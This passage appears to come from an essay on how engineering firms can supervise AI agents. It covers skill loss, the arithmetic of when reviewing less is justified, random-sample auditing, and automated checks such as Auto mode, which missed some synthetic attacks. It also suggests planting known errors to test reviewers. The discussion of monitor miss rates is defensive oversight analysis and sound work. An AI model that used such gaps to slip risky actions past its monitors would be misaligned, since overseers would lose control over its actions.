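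The distinction is useful, but the two may be hard to separate during training. A graduate who has set up fifty stress analyses by hand has also seen fifty stress plots and made mistakes with boundary conditions. If an agent does the set-up, the firm has to provide that experience another way. Supervision can include learning. The GKN engineer who worked one step at a time learned how the task and the tool worked while the agent wrote the code, but gave up much of the convenience of delegating.

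The user's skill matters most when a session runs into trouble. Among sessions with errors, failed tests or a frustrated user, Anthropic found clear evidence of eventual success in 4% of novices' sessions and 15% of experts'. Of these troubled sessions, 19% of novices' failed without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so the two measures may not be fully independent.

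Across all sessions, most of the benefit came from moving from novice to intermediate, and much less came from moving from intermediate to expert. If engineering is similar, experienced engineers losing a little skill is a smaller worry than new engineers never becoming competent.

### The case for reviewing less

One could object that skimming may be sensible when an agent is almost always correct, because carefully reviewing everything wastes time.

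The arithmetic supports this up to a point. A check that is certain to reveal an error is worthwhile, as before, if its cost v is less than (1 − s)L, where s is the chance that the work is right. If the reviewer catches an error only with probability d, this becomes

v < d(1 − s)L

Suppose an agent makes a mistake in one load file in 500, and each mistake takes five hours to fix. Even a perfect check would save an average of 36 seconds per file, so a ten-minute review of every file would take far more time than it saved. If each mistake instead wasted 1,000 hours, a perfect check would save an average of two hours per file. A reviewer who caught as small a share of errors as Anthropic's testers did would save about 16 minutes.

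So the objection is right about routine work with small consequences, as long as the firm knows the error rate. By the rule for clean runs, a firm must check about 1,500 files without finding a mistake before it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 500, but few engineering tasks repeat that often under the same conditions.

The firm also has to notice if the error rate rises after review stops. It can do this by checking a random sample. If reviewers check a share x of the files, the agent gets a share f of them wrong and reviewers catch a share d of the errors they see, the first detected error comes after an average of

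1/(xfd) files

If an agent starts to get 5% of files wrong and a reviewer checks a random 10% of them, a reviewer who catches every error will find the first one after 200 files on average. A reviewer who catches half will take 400 files, and by then the agent will have made about 20 mistakes. Random sampling therefore suits work that the firm can still correct. It cannot be relied on to catch a mistake in a single irreversible order, and it does not replace the review that the law requires of a licensed engineer.

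### Reducing the load

Automated checks have the strongest evidence of the remedies, although that evidence comes from software. Auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also tested it with synthetic attacks. Auto mode missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic used some of the attacks to improve it. An engineering firm can run similar checks on units, mesh quality and stress limits before a person reviews a design.

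Automated review can also create work. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments on the changes they review are valid. Automated review that raises many false alarms would only give the engineer something else to approve by habit.

Better questions come next, since agents can learn to ask fewer needless ones and *Human Tool* found less effort when an agent asked selectively. The evidence for grouping questions is indirect, because no experiment here compares grouped questions with separate ones. But the higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people think more about a few substantial decisions than about many small ones.

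Choosing what to review by risk is sensible but not yet common. In the survey of code review, 25% of developers used AI to decide which changes deserved attention, and 13% used it to decide between pull requests. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review and keeping track of the code that people no longer read. A design firm should prioritize reviews by what a mistake would do and how hard it would be to reverse, rather than by the agent's own risk rating, because an agent that has missed an error will also rate its work as low-risk.

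The engineer with eight agents can combine several of these measures. Suppose each agent's daily output takes half an hour to review, automated checks halve that time, and the engineer answers questions in three sessions a day. The engineer then needs 12 minutes to recover from each session, however many questions it covers.

| Arrangement | Questions | Review | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight agents, 48 separate questions | 16 hours | 4 hours | 20 hours |
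| Needless questions removed | 8 hours | 4 hours | 12 hours |
| Remaining 24 questions grouped | 3.8 hours | 4 hours | 7.8 hours |
| Automated checks first | 3.8 hours | 2 hours | 5.8 hours |
| Same measures, four agents | 2.2 hours | 1 hour | 3.2 hours |

Once the needless questions are gone, grouping the rest saves the most time. But the agents have to wait for the next session, so grouping works best when they have other work to do. Even with all the measures in place, supervising eight agents takes up most of the engineer's day. A firm that wants its engineers to review carefully may therefore have to limit how many agents each one supervises.

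Some of the time this frees should go to practice. Bainbridge argued that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need an operator, may need the greatest investment in training. No study cited here tests how much practice an engineer needs to supervise agents well. A firm could start by having each engineer do one analysis a month without an agent, then compare the result with an agent's work on the same task. It could also occasionally plant a known error in a design package, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, and use the share of errors that engineers catch to decide whether they have too much to review.
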